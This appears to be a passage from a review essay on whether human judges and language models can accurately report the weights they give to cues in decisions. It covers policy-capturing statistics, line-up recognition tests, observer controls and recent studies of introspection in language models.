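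Noise in the captured weights can also produce flattening. It spreads the weights out, so the cue with the largest captured weight is often one that the regression overestimated, and a judge who reports its true weight will seem to understate it. *Regressive Judgment* points out that any judgment that correlates imperfectly with another variable must be regressive, meaning less extreme than that variable once both are on the same scale. If the captured weights have a reliability of .7, the expected slope of reported weights on captured weights is only .7, even for a perfectly accurate judge.

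The two artefacts compound. If squaring gives a truthful judge a slope of .54, and the squared index has a reliability of .7, the slope falls to about .38. That is slightly flatter than the hypothetical loan officer's slope of .41, and the loan officer did misdescribe the weights.

### Counting the cues a judge used

Small samples are an even bigger problem when researchers count how many cues a judge uses. Many studies treat a cue as used only if its coefficient is statistically significant. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (Beckstead, 2007) gives an example with six cues and 30 cases, in which one cue had a coefficient of .267 with a standard error of .146. The ratio of the two is 1.83, short of the 2.07 needed for significance, so a researcher following this rule would say that the judge ignored the cue. But if the true coefficient were .267, a study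 of this size would detect it only 42% of the time.

The number of cues a judge appears to use also depends on how strict the significance test is. Beckstead cites a study of 26 psychiatrists who decided whether to prescribe the antipsychotic drug haloperidol based on eight symptoms. The average psychiatrist "used" 2.4 symptoms at the 5% significance level, 1.9 at the 1% level and 1.0 at the 0.1% level. If a psychiatrist had claimed to use three, the size of the overstatement would have depended on which level the researchers chose.

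The most striking case is an earlier study by Phelps and Shanteau, in which seven expert livestock judges rated the breeding quality of pigs. They worked first from 128 descriptions with 11 uncorrelated cues and then from eight photographs that they rated twice. Going by the number of significant cues, they seemed to use 10.1 cues on average with the descriptions but only 0.9 with the photographs. Phelps and Shanteau attributed the difference to the natural correlations among the cues in the photographs. But when Beckstead calculated effect sizes, the typical cue had a larger effect with the photographs for four of the seven judges. Small samples tend to exaggerate effect sizes, so this doesn't prove that the judges used as many cues in both tasks, but it does show that counting significant cues was a poor way to measure how many they used.

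This problem mostly doesn't arise with language models, because researchers can run as many cases as they can pay for. With 300 cases instead of 30, and everything else unchanged, the ratio in Beckstead's example would rise from 1.83 to about 6.5. Researchers can also ask for the stated weights many times and average the answers. In very large samples, however, even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant, so researchers need to decide in advance how large an effect must be before they say the model used a cue.

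Repetition won't remove all the unreliability. Asking a question a thousand times in the same words won't show whether the model would give different weights if the question were worded differently. A task with five attributes also yields a correlation over only five pairs of numbers, however precisely researchers measure each one, so a stable estimate of self-insight requires many tasks as well as many choices.

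### Correlated cues

When cues are correlated, the same policy can produce different captured weights in different sets of cases. For example, suppose a judge's rating is exactly $2X+Y$, and both cues have the same spread. If the cues are uncorrelated, Hoffman's relative weights are 80% for $X$ and 20% for $Y$. If they correlate .5, the weights become 71% and 29%. The plain correlations between the cues and the ratings also change, from .89 to .94 for $X$ and from .45 to .76 for $Y$.

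The raw regression coefficients are still 2 and 1. A raw coefficient is the change in the rating for one more unit of the cue, such as one more year of age. A standardised coefficient is the raw coefficient multiplied by the spread of the cue and divided by the spread of the ratings, so it depends on the set of cases. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) captured the policies of 14 judges under three patterns of correlation among the cues. The standardised coefficients and the correlations changed significantly from one pattern to another, but the raw coefficients did not. With 14 judges, the lack of a significant change in the raw coefficients could partly reflect low statistical power, but it would also be expected if the judges kept to the same policies.

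Even raw coefficients are hard to estimate when cues are correlated. In the second diamond experiment by John and Edwards, colour and clarity correlated .86 for some of the students. The price formula gave colour a weight of 60 and clarity a weight of 20, and added random noise. A regression on the 100 true prices gave clarity a negative weight. A student who correctly said that clarity raised the price would have seemed wrong when compared with the regression. When John and Edwards used ridge regression, which shrinks unstable coefficients, the weight for clarity became positive.

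Removing the correlations can cause a different problem. Newell and Shanks give an example from Harries and colleagues of a doctor who treats excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable, because real patients with one often have the other. Suppose the doctor uses whichever of the two comes to mind, each half the time, and always gives cholesterol the same weight as the one used. In a study with uncorrelated cues, the captured weights will be 50 for cholesterol and 25 for each of the others. The doctor may reasonably call all three equally important, and will then seem to have overstated two minor cues.

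Reilly and Doherty found that stated and captured weights correlated more strongly when they kept the natural correlations among cues than when they reduced or eliminated them. Orthogonal designs, which use uncorrelated cues, may therefore have made people's self-insight look worse than it is in the cases they normally judge.

With language models, researchers can mostly solve the estimation problem by running more cases. When two cues correlate at .86, a study needs about four times as many cases to reach the same precision as with uncorrelated cues, and at .95 it needs about ten times as many. That is manageable with a model but would be impractical with busy doctors. More cases don't settle which index to report, however, and they don't help if the model treats two cues as substitutes. Researchers could check for substitution by comparing the weights captured from natural cases with those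 captured from cases where the cues are uncorrelated. They can rarely ask people to judge enough cases for this comparison.

### Importance in general and in these cases

Raw coefficients come in different units, so a coefficient per dollar of rent can't be compared directly with one per square metre of floor area. To say whether rent or floor area matters more, a researcher has to choose how large a change in each to compare, usually the range of values in the study.

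Suppose someone rating flats takes off one point for every $100 of monthly rent and adds one point for every 10 square metres. In one set of flats, rents run from $1,000 to $1,200 and areas from 40 to 100 square metres. Rent can then move the rating by two points and area by six, so rent's share of the total movement is 25% and area's is 75%. In another set, rents run from $600 to $1,800 and areas from 60 to 80 square metres. Rent can now move the rating by 12 points and area by two, so the shares are 86% and 14%.

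If this person says that, in general, rent counts for 60% and area for 40% when they choose a flat, they will seem to overstate rent in the first study and understate it in the second. In the second, their stated weights will also seem more even than the weights they actually used. Goldstein (1990), in *Judgments of relative importance in decision making*, distinguished global importance, which concerns the attribute in general, from local importance, which concerns the particular options on offer.

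When people are asked how important an attribute is, they seem to use something close to the global meaning of importance. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments that varied the range of outcomes on each attribute, and direct ratings of importance did not change with the range. Such ratings therefore match captured weights poorly when those weights depend on the range, even if the person giving the ratings knows how they decide.

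Measuring global importance separately may not be enough to fix this if the measure is a single number. According to *Attribute value functions as global interpretations of attribute importance*, research on how the global and local measures relate has been inconclusive because using a single number means assuming that importance increases linearly with the range. An extra 10 square metres, for example, may matter a great deal in a tiny flat and hardly at all in a large one.

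Theorists don't agree on what a weight should include either. *The Concept of Weight in Judgment and Decision Making* (Shanteau, 1980) found that researchers in the tradition behind policy capturing count the effect of a cue's range as part of its weight, while others count it as part of the value that a judge attaches to each level of the cue. A judge who has never heard of this dispute can't be expected to settle it when dividing up 100 points. Newell and Shanks also point out that some judges, when asked how important a cue is, may say how well it predicts the true outcome instead of how much it affected their own judgments.

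All of this threatens tests on language models at least as much as tests on people. Plunkett and colleagues' equation divides each difference by the attribute's full range, so a captured weight describes the effect of going from the lowest value in the set to the highest. A person who has just made 100 choices has seen that range, but a model that reports its weights in a fresh context window sees only the options in the prompt. It has to guess the range unless its training or the prompt supplies it. Running more choices won't help, but stating the range in the question would, as would asking about a specific change, such as how many extra dollars of rent would cancel out 10 more square metres.

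### Judges who don't use a weighted sum

The hardest problem comes when the judge follows a rule that isn't a weighted sum. A loan officer might approve an application only if the applicant has enough income, has no recent default and has proved their identity. Suppose 50% of applicants meet the first condition, 80% the second and 95% the third, independently of one another. If a researcher regresses the officer's decisions on the three cues, the standardised coefficients for income, default and identity make up 58%, 29% and 13% of their total.

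The officer says that all three conditions matter equally, because failing any one of them means rejection, and gives each a third of the points. This describes the rule exactly. Compared with the regression weights, though, it looks like the classic failure of self-insight, with too little weight on the major cue and too much on the minor ones. The regression correctly attributes most of the variation in the decisions to income, but the officer was describing how the rule works.

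Rakow and his colleagues asked mental health practitioners how they decided which patients to prioritise, and gave them a choice of descriptions based on familiar tools such as balance sheets and trouble-shooting guides. Many chose descriptions in which they looked at some information only when earlier information called for it, or in which a strength on one cue could not make up for a weakness on another. They could be wrong about how they decide, but if a researcher asks them for a fixed list of weights, they have to misdescribe the method they believe they use.

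When judges can describe more complicated policies, their accounts sometimes contain information that a regression misses. In *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making*, judges stated policies that made one cue's meaning depend on another, and these policies explained variation in the judgments that the linear regression did not. Newell and Shanks describe a study in which Ikomi and Guion used structured interviews to draw out the policies of 19 flight instructors. For 12 of them, the interview policy predicted their judgments better than the captured weights did.

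Other evidence suggests that measurement doesn't produce the whole gap. Reilly and Doherty tested stated and captured weights on judgments the regression had not used, and the captured weights predicted better in nearly every case. This is a strong result because neither squaring nor overfitting can explain it. It doesn't fully rule out a problem with the format, though. If a judge doesn't use a weighted sum, the regression still finds the weighted sum that comes closest to the judgments, while the judge has to guess what it would be. This gives the captured weights an advantage that has nothing to do with the judge's self-insight.

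One remedy is to test the form of the rule before estimating any weights. Shanteau notes that researchers in information integration theory, a school of judgment research, did this routinely, reasoning that weights are only as valid as the model they come from. Morris and colleagues did something similar when they fitted shortcut rules as well as weighted sums.

A language model may also use thresholds, vetoes or combinations of cues. Fitting a weighted sum to a huge number of cases can then make the problem worse by giving the wrong equation very precise coefficients. But having that many cases also lets researchers compare many rules and check each on fresh data, which can expose the error. Researchers have good reason to expect roughly a weighted sum when they have trained a model on choices that follow one, but much less reason when a model screens job applications in its ordinary way.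 It would then be better to let the model describe its rule in its own terms, turn that description into predictions, and see how well they match new decisions.

### What a fair test would require

Newell and Shanks reviewed self-insight research as part of a broader argument that psychologists have exaggerated unconscious influences on decisions. They set out four criteria for a test of whether people are aware of what influenced them:

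- **Reliability.** Factors that don't affect the behaviour, such as a wish to look good, shouldn't affect the report.
- **Relevance.** The question should concern the information that actually drove the behaviour.
- **Immediacy.** People should report during the task or as soon as possible afterwards.
- **Sensitivity.** The conditions should make it as easy as possible to retrieve the knowledge, for instance by showing the same cues again.

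Relevance is the easiest to get wrong. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers tended to choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, but said they had chosen on quality and denied that position had any effect. Newell and Shanks argue that the shoppers may have been right. If they compared the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last, they would end up with the rightmost pair while judging only quality. Position would have affected the order of comparison without being a reason for the choice. This is possible, but Nisbett and Wilson didn't ask about such a rule, so their study can't show that the shoppers used one.

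People report their cue weights more accurately when asked soon after each judgment. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues (2003), participants learned to judge job candidates from ability tests labelled with letters, then judged 40 more without feedback before rating how relevant each test was. They did this for three jobs in one session, with the same letters each time. Newell and Shanks think it unsurprising that the ratings were poor. When Lagnado and colleagues (2006) asked participants after every prediction how much they had relied on each cue, the answers correlated strongly with weights estimated from their predictions on nearby trials.

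McLaren, Dunn and colleagues, in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, reply that asking for ratings during the task could change how people do it. Someone rating every cue after every decision may start to decide more deliberately. Lagnado's group had found that the ratings did not affect accuracy, but McLaren and colleagues point out that two different strategies can be equally accurate. They are right, and the objection is serious because the best conditions for measuring self-insight may also create it.

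Ryan Ogilvie and Peter Carruthers raise a different objection. They argue that an accurate report doesn't show that the knowledge in it played any part in the decision. People might work out their policy afterwards, or recognise it from a memory they were not conscious of at the time. In their response, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell accept that many tests measure knowledge people may have constructed after the decision, and that it is hard to show that even an immediate report describes a cause. They also welcome Rakow's argument about the two recoveries.

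The relevance criterion is hard to apply without circularity. Shlomi Sher and Piotr Winkielman note that relevance depends on what caused the behaviour, so a researcher with a mistaken theory of the cause will ask the wrong question. They add that researchers who hope to find unconscious influences have an incentive to use weak tests of awareness. A defender of self-insight can also always propose another question that the judge might have answered correctly, but this counts as evidence only if someone asks the question and checks the answer against new decisions.

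Some of these criteria are easier to meet with language models. Plunkett and colleagues used nearly the same prompt for choices and reports, which helps with sensitivity. Immediacy matters less for a model that reports in a fresh context window, because its parameters don't change between the choice and the report, and it has no memory of the choice to lose. Researchers can also test McLaren's objection directly by running the same cases with and without a request for weights, in a fresh context each time, and comparing the captured weights as well as the accuracy. This is difficult with people because the first round of judgments may affect the second.

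Ogilvie and Carruthers's objection is harder to answer. Better indices and more cases would measure the match between a model's stated and captured weights more precisely, but they wouldn't show whether the report came from introspection, a stored fact or general knowledge.

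## Asking judges to recognise their own policy

In a recognition test, the researcher provides descriptions of policies, so judges don't have to describe their own as they do when they state their weights. Each judge sees a set of captured policies and tries to pick out their own from those of other people who made the same kind of judgment.

People can often recognise a face they couldn't describe, and they may be able to recognise their own policy in the same way. Someone dividing 100 points among cues has to turn a vague sense of how they decide into numbers, but in a line-up they only have to notice which profile fits best. The hypothetical loan officer who gave income 35 points, when its actual weight was 60, could still pick out their own profile if most colleagues relied mainly on other cues.

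The result therefore depends on who else is in the line-up. Suppose one colleague's captured weights were 40, 25, 17, 10 and 8. The officer's stated weights of 35, 25, 18, 12 and 10 are much closer to these than to the officer's own captured weights, so the officer might well pick the colleague. Even a judge who knows their policy perfectly will do no better than chance if everyone else has the same policy.

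### Students judging jobs and room-mates

Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty used this test in *A note on the assessment of self-insight in judgment research* (1989). Forty students rated 115 job offers with 19 cues each. Their self-insight was poor by the usual measure, since stated and captured weights correlated only .20 when the students stated their weights before the task and .44 afterwards. Yet the students picked out their own policies from everyone else's far more often than chance, according to Harries's doctoral thesis, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (1995), which repeated the test with doctors.

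Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, had four groups of about 20 students rate 100 potential room-mates. Each group saw either six or 12 cues, which were either uncorrelated or correlated as in real life. With uncorrelated cues, stated and captured weights correlated .43 for six cues and .69 for 12. With realistic cues, the correlations were .66 and .92. Part of that increase may come from the scoring, because Reilly and Doherty combined the realistic cues into five broader factors before comparing the weights, and errors on individual cues can cancel within a factor.

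The students with the .92 were good at recognising their policies, but those with 12 uncorrelated cues were better. Policies in the uncorrelated group were probably easier to tell apart, because the students agreed with one another less. Their ratings correlated .41 on average between pairs of students, compared with .58 in the group with 12 realistic cues.

Reilly and Doherty also checked how well each student's stated weights alone would have identified the student's captured policy, counting a success if that policy was the closest or second-closest match. Only the group with 12 uncorrelated cues had significantly more successes than chance, but students in the other groups still recognised their captured policies. This is the best evidence that a line-up can reveal knowledge that stated weights don't capture. It isn't conclusive, because a real effect can easily fail to reach significance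 in groups this small.

### Doctors choosing from 12 policies

Harries, Evans and Dennis (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, gave the test to 32 British family doctors. The thesis has the details. The doctors had already judged imaginary patients for cholesterol-lowering and migraine-preventing drugs, and had rated the importance of 13 cues for each decision. About ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of cue weights, one showing their own policy and 11 showing those of randomly chosen other doctors. They picked and ranked the three most likely to be theirs. Harries counted a hit if the doctor's own policy was among the three, so the chance level was 25%.

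Each doctor did this first with captured policies and then with stated ones. Thirty doctors completed each line-up, so guessing would give about 7.5 hits and 2.5 correct first choices.

| Decision | Policies in the line-up | Hits | Correct first choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol | Captured | 17 | 7 |
| Cholesterol | Stated | 18 | 12 |
| Migraine | Captured | 12 | 5 |
| Migraine | Stated | 12 | 6 |

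The cholesterol result is strong. Thirty doctors who were guessing would get 17 or more hits only about twice in 10,000 attempts. The migraine result is weaker than it looks in the thesis. The thesis gives a probability of .029, but that is the probability of exactly 12 hits. The probability of 12 or more is about .05.

The doctors were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the captured policies fitted to their behaviour. This is surprising if stated weights faithfully record what people believe about themselves. But the doctors may have forgotten the ratings they gave ten months earlier, and their stated policies tended to be more alike than their captured ones, which should make the stated policies harder to tell apart. Harries also found little connection between recognising a policy and describing it accurately. For the cholesterol decision, stated and captured weights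 correlated .68 among doctors who recognised their captured policy and .63 among those who didn't.

Harries suggests that doctors may simply have picked whichever profile looked most like good practice, so those with conventional policies chose correctly. In the line-ups of stated policies, the doctors who succeeded did tend to have policies more like the others shown. But a shared idea of good practice could explain only which doctors succeeded, not how many. If all the doctors had ranked the profiles by the same ideal and picked the top three, only those with conventional policies would have succeeded, and the average success rate would still have been about 25%.

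To reach 57%, the doctors must have known something about how their own policies differed from the others. That knowledge may have come from a principle they held rather than from observing their own behaviour. For example, some doctors said they withheld cholesterol drugs from smokers to persuade them to stop smoking, and a doctor with that rule could look for a chart on which smoking counted against treatment.

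### What the doctors looked at

The second study tested whether people's stated weights reflect what they paid attention to. Thirty of the doctors judged 100 of the cholesterol patients again, but the screen at first showed only the names of the 13 cues. The doctors pressed a key to reveal each value they wanted. They typically looked at six or seven cues per patient, while the regressions detected an effect of only about four.

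Harries compared the doctors' earlier importance ratings with how often they looked at each cue and with their captured weights, leaving out 11 doctors whose policies had apparently changed or couldn't be captured. For the other 19, the ratings correlated .65 on average with how often they looked and .46 with the captured weights. The ratings therefore matched how often the doctors looked at a cue better than how much it changed their decisions.

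Attention would also explain an asymmetry in the doctors' reports. Cues that they said didn't matter generally had no detectable effect, but only some of the cues that they said did matter had one. A doctor has to notice a fact to use it, but can easily notice it without using it. Shepard's idea that people remember attending to each factor at some point also predicts that they will overstate how many cues they use.

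The true difference is probably smaller than the one between .65 and .46, though. Counting key presses is more reliable than estimating regression weights from 100 inconsistent judgments, so measurement error lowers the .46 more than the .65. The doctors had also given their ratings after the original task, and these correlated .55 with the weights captured from that task. In the thesis, the patterns of looking and use correlate .59, about as strongly as the doctors' ratings correlated with their captured weights, although the 2000 paper calls the two patterns dissimilar.

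Medical training could have produced the same results even if the doctors did not remember what they had attended to. They tended to overrate the same cues, including high blood pressure and a family history of heart disease, and their stated policies agreed with one another more than their captured policies did. If they had all learned that these facts matter, they would both look them up and call them important. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to change what doctors notice without changing what they believe, for instance by displaying a randomly chosen cue in large type. If attention drives the reports, that cue should gain more stated weight than captured weight.

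### A recognition test for language models

A researcher could run the line-up on language models by fine-tuning 12 copies of one model on choices that follow 12 different sets of weights. They would estimate each copy's policy from its choices on new cases, then show all 12 profiles to every copy in a fresh context window and ask which one describes how it chooses. With one pick from 12 profiles, chance accuracy is about 8%. The other copies' profiles make good distractors because all the copies start with the same general knowledge.

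Language models can favour an answer because of its position or label, so the researcher should shuffle the profiles and repeat the question many times. Even a thousand answers from one copy concern only one policy, so a convincing result would need several sets of 12 copies, each set trained on new weights.

A model might also pick the most plausible or typical profile. When every copy sees the same line-up, this can't raise the average score, because the copy whose profile it is gets it right and the other 11 get it wrong. But it can raise the score of a model tested alone, such as one that screens loan applications for a bank, because that model's policy may be the only sensible one in the line-up. As a control, the researcher can ask other models which profile belongs to the bank's model. If they choose correctly just as often, the bank's model hasn't shown any special knowledge of itself.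 The researcher can also have other models rate the profiles beforehand and use distractors that are equally plausible and equally close to the average.

A high score may require very little knowledge. Suppose there are five cues, and the weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative. A copy that knows only which of its cues has the largest weight can discard most of the 12 profiles, guess among the rest, and score about 39%. If it also knows the sign of that weight, it scores about 60%.

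Testing finer knowledge requires more similar profiles. A researcher could show a model its captured policy beside flatter and steeper versions that keep the cues in the same order. If the model states flattened weights but picks the correct profile, the flattening probably arises when it turns its knowledge into numbers. If it picks the flatter profile, a different response format won't solve the problem.

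The line-up adds nothing to the model's stated weights if the model just works out those weights and picks the closest profile. Researchers can use Reilly and Doherty's check here too, by calculating how often the stated weights would identify the right profile and seeing whether the model does better. A model may also fail because it can't match profiles to choices at all, so it should first try to match another copy's profile to a list of that copy's choices. A model's failure to recognise its own policy is informative only if it passes this test.

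The profiles mustn't give away the answer by accident either. For the first eight doctors, the experimenter may have known which chart was correct and could have unintentionally hinted at it, although Harries found no clear sign of this. With a model, a difference in rounding between the target and the distractors could also reveal the correct profile, so all profiles should come from the same estimation procedure and have the same format.

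Researchers could also adapt the doctors' second study. In Plunkett and colleagues' experiments, the prompt contained all five attributes, so the model had nothing to look up. If it had to request each attribute to see it before choosing, researchers could compare its stated weights with both its requests and its captured weights. These requests would parallel the doctors' key presses more closely than the model's attention weights, which govern how it combines information from different parts of the text.

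## Comparing the judge with an outside observer

A judge can describe their weights accurately without introspection. The auditors, for example, may just have repeated textbook lessons. Someone choosing flats can notice that they nearly always took the cheaper one and conclude that rent mattered to them. Anyone else who knew the lessons or had watched the choices could have given the same answer.

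An observer control tests whether a judge has privileged access, meaning knowledge of one's own processing that an outsider with the same visible evidence would lack. The researcher gives an outsider the same cases, often along with the judge's choices, and asks the outsider to guess the judge's weights. If the guesses are as accurate as the judge's own account, the account is no evidence of privileged access. If the judge's account is more accurate, privileged access is one possible explanation, and how convincing it is depends on what information the outsider had.

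### Reports that come from common beliefs

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When people explain a choice, they report the causes they judge plausible. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there has probably asked themselves why people enjoy parties, and at most checked that nobody they strongly dislike was there. They probably haven't examined how the guests affected their mood.

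This argument implies that people's reports should be accurate when the real cause is plausible and inaccurate when it isn't, and that outsiders from the same culture should be right and wrong in the same cases. Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested these predictions by asking women to read a woman's long application to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. Versions of the file differed in whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. Some participants also expected to meet her.

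The participants rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for that person.

| Quality rated | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with true effects |
|---|---|---|
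| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The participants reported very accurately what affected their judgments of intelligence, a trait for which common beliefs about what matters are fairly clear. But the observers' guesses correlated .98 with the true effects, so the participants' accuracy was no evidence that they had introspected. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

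The experiment avoids some of the measurement problems of policy capturing, because the researchers varied the facts themselves and could compare average ratings with and without each one. But the correlations are very imprecise because each covers only five facts. The 95% interval around −.31 runs from roughly −.94 to .79. The figures also compare group averages, and each participant saw only one version of the file, so the design can't show whether a particular woman knew what had influenced her. Critics complained that the statistical tests were inappropriate, and a reanalysis found evidence that participants did have some access to their own mental processes.

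A close match with observers doesn't show that participants and observers used the same method, either. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that treating this similarity as evidence against access confounds the test. A participant might notice that the academic record raised her rating of the applicant's intelligence, while an observer correctly guesses that it would. Their answers would agree, although only the participant had introspected. The comparison is therefore most informative for judges with unusual policies, because an observer who relies on common beliefs will get those policies wrong.

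Nisbett and Wilson also wrote that they had chosen the situations in their studies largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. That choice makes the studies a poor guide to how often people are wrong in general, even though Nisbett and Wilson's predictions about what would influence participants were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. On this view, as on Newell and Shanks's, the shoppers who favoured the rightmost stockings may have known how they were deciding. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it is less helpful to someone reviewing decisions for fairness, who also needs to know the causes.

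Nisbett and Wilson accepted that their studies couldn't show that people are never accurate about their own mental processes. They suggested that a stronger test might alert people to pay careful attention to their thinking while it happened, though they considered such procedures unlike ordinary life.

### People against paid observers

Morris and colleagues gave participants that kind of warning, telling them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would later have to report it. In two studies, the 100 choices were between hypothetical homes to rent. In a third, they were between real films, and participants had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had chosen.

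Each observer in a separate group watched the 100 choices of one of these "deciders". They saw each pair of options, learned which one the decider had picked, and had to press the same button. They then answered the same questions about the decider's weights. Observers earned a bonus for accuracy and deciders didn't, so if anything the observers had more reason to try.

| Choices | Deciders | Average correlation of stated and captured weights | Without people who used one attribute | Observers' average correlation |
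|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 237 | .80 | .75 | .63 |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 251 | .86 | .82 | not tested |
| Films | 235 | .57 | .52 | .32 |

The column without one-attribute users matters because someone who chose entirely by size, for example, could get a perfect correlation just by saying so. About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films. The remaining participants still did well, and not only because they knew which attributes they had ignored. The correlations were .71, .80 and .42 when the researchers counted only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes.

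Participants were less accurate about the rule they had used, which for most of them was a shortcut rather than the full weighted sum. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their combination of shortcuts, compared with 17% expected by chance, so most people got at least part of their method wrong.

These results would have surprised most researchers in the field. Morris and colleagues described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of .44 between stated and captured weights. Only three predicted .80, and none predicted a higher value. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average prediction of .32. However, the scientists' predictions about shortcuts were almost exactly right.

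The gap between deciders and observers is good evidence that people know more about their own weights than another person can work out by watching them. But the observers had to estimate the weights in their heads. The researchers calculated the captured weights from the same 100 choices that the observers saw, so an observer with the right statistical software could have matched those weights perfectly.

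Deciders may also have had private knowledge that doesn't come from introspection. Someone who has always hated small flats can report a large weight on size without having noticed anything about how they made the last 100 choices. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of such knowledge, but people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers demographically similar to their decider did no better than others. Age, race and gender probably reveal little about a person's taste in flats, so the second check is fairly weak. The researchers propose a better test, in which experimenters would secretly alter how people choose in a way they couldn't predict, then see whether their reports change to match.

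The findings also may not carry over to doctors and stockbrokers. The participants were lay people stating their own preferences, with every attribute shown in a table, and they had been told in advance to monitor themselves. A person choosing a film can consult their own tastes, but a doctor estimating a patient's risk is trying to be right about something outside themselves. Doctors also share training, so a colleague should be a much better observer of a doctor than a stranger is of someone choosing films. The study shows that people can have good self-insight under favourable conditions, but not how often experts have it at work.

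Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured explained the variation, including people's ratings of their own self-insight, so a judge's confidence in their insight apparently doesn't predict whether they have it. Some of the variation may be measurement noise, since each person's correlation covers only nine attributes.

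### One language model predicting another

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) used a second language model as the observer. The models in the study, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, are now old and much weaker than current ones, but later work still builds on the design. In a typical question, the first model saw an unfinished sentence and had to give the second character of the word it would write next, without reasoning in writing first. If the sentence ended with "Mount" and the model would continue with "Fuji", the right answer was "u". The researchers checked the answer by having the model continue the sentence in a separate context window.

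Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 correct answers about its own behaviour. They fine-tuned other models on the same number of answers about the first model, then tested all of them on new kinds of prompts. Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, because its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

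The researchers suggest that the models use self-simulation, which means internally computing what they would write and then reading off the property they were asked about. This would also explain why the models failed at questions about long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, because they can't compute a whole review before producing the first word.

In the test closest to reporting cue weights, the advantage disappeared. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a hint or a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?" would change an answer, which amounts to asking whether a particular cue would matter. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. Both did much better than the 50% baseline, so the effects of these cues on Llama were partly predictable, but Llama had no special knowledge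 of them. A model that can predict what it will write may still not know what will influence it.

### When the observer is nearly the same model

Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data and in many other ways, which makes the self-prediction advantage hard to interpret. If Llama answers a question about itself with the next word that seems most natural, that will tend to be the word Llama would actually produce, whereas GPT-4o has to correct for the difference between its own most natural word and Llama's. A third model that closely resembled Llama might predict Llama almost as well as Llama predicts itself.

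Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For pairs of sentences that differed in grammar, they measured how much more probability each model assigned to one sentence than to the other. They also asked each model which sentence was better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a near-copy's.

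The researchers found no such advantage. The more alike two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing beyond this similarity. The matches were weak, with no correlation above .25. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result, even for random strings of words where no answer was correct and general knowledge of English could hardly help.

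This is a strong reason to control for similarity, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between Llama and GPT-4o was due to similarity. Song and colleagues didn't fine-tune their models to report on themselves, and Binder's models were also poor at self-prediction before they were fine-tuned for it. The two studies may simply show that models can't do this until someone trains them to.

Another experiment by Binder and colleagues comes closer to a comparison with a near-copy. They took a version of GPT-4o that they had trained to predict itself, then changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on another model's responses. The second round of training included no questions about how it would behave. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The old version was a very similar model,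 so similarity alone explains this result less well. Self-simulation would explain it easily, because a model that simulates itself will simulate its current behaviour.

### Reading the output and reading the input

Like the person choosing flats, a language model can infer something about itself from what it has produced. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then say whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. They were willing to call a correct answer introspection in a "lightweight" sense, provided the temperature had caused the answer.

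Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) consider this too generous in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They compare it to showing someone a thermometer reading taken while that person slept and asking whether they have a fever. The person can answer correctly, but so can anyone else who sees the reading.

Their experiments support the comparison. The four models they tested nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting, and a low one when asked for a factual sentence. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence, and neither did better than chance.

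A model may be able to answer a question about itself without using its own output if the question contains enough information. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel re-examined experiments in which models seemed to know about their own internal activity. In one, researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal response to them, and the model learned from examples to predict the group for new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a basic encoding of the words in each sentence, taken before the model processed them further. These classifiers predicted the groups as well as the model did, or better.

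They also tried labels that were independent of what the sentences meant. These labels still reflected a definite pattern in the model's internal activity, so a model that could observe this activity could in principle have predicted them. But the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

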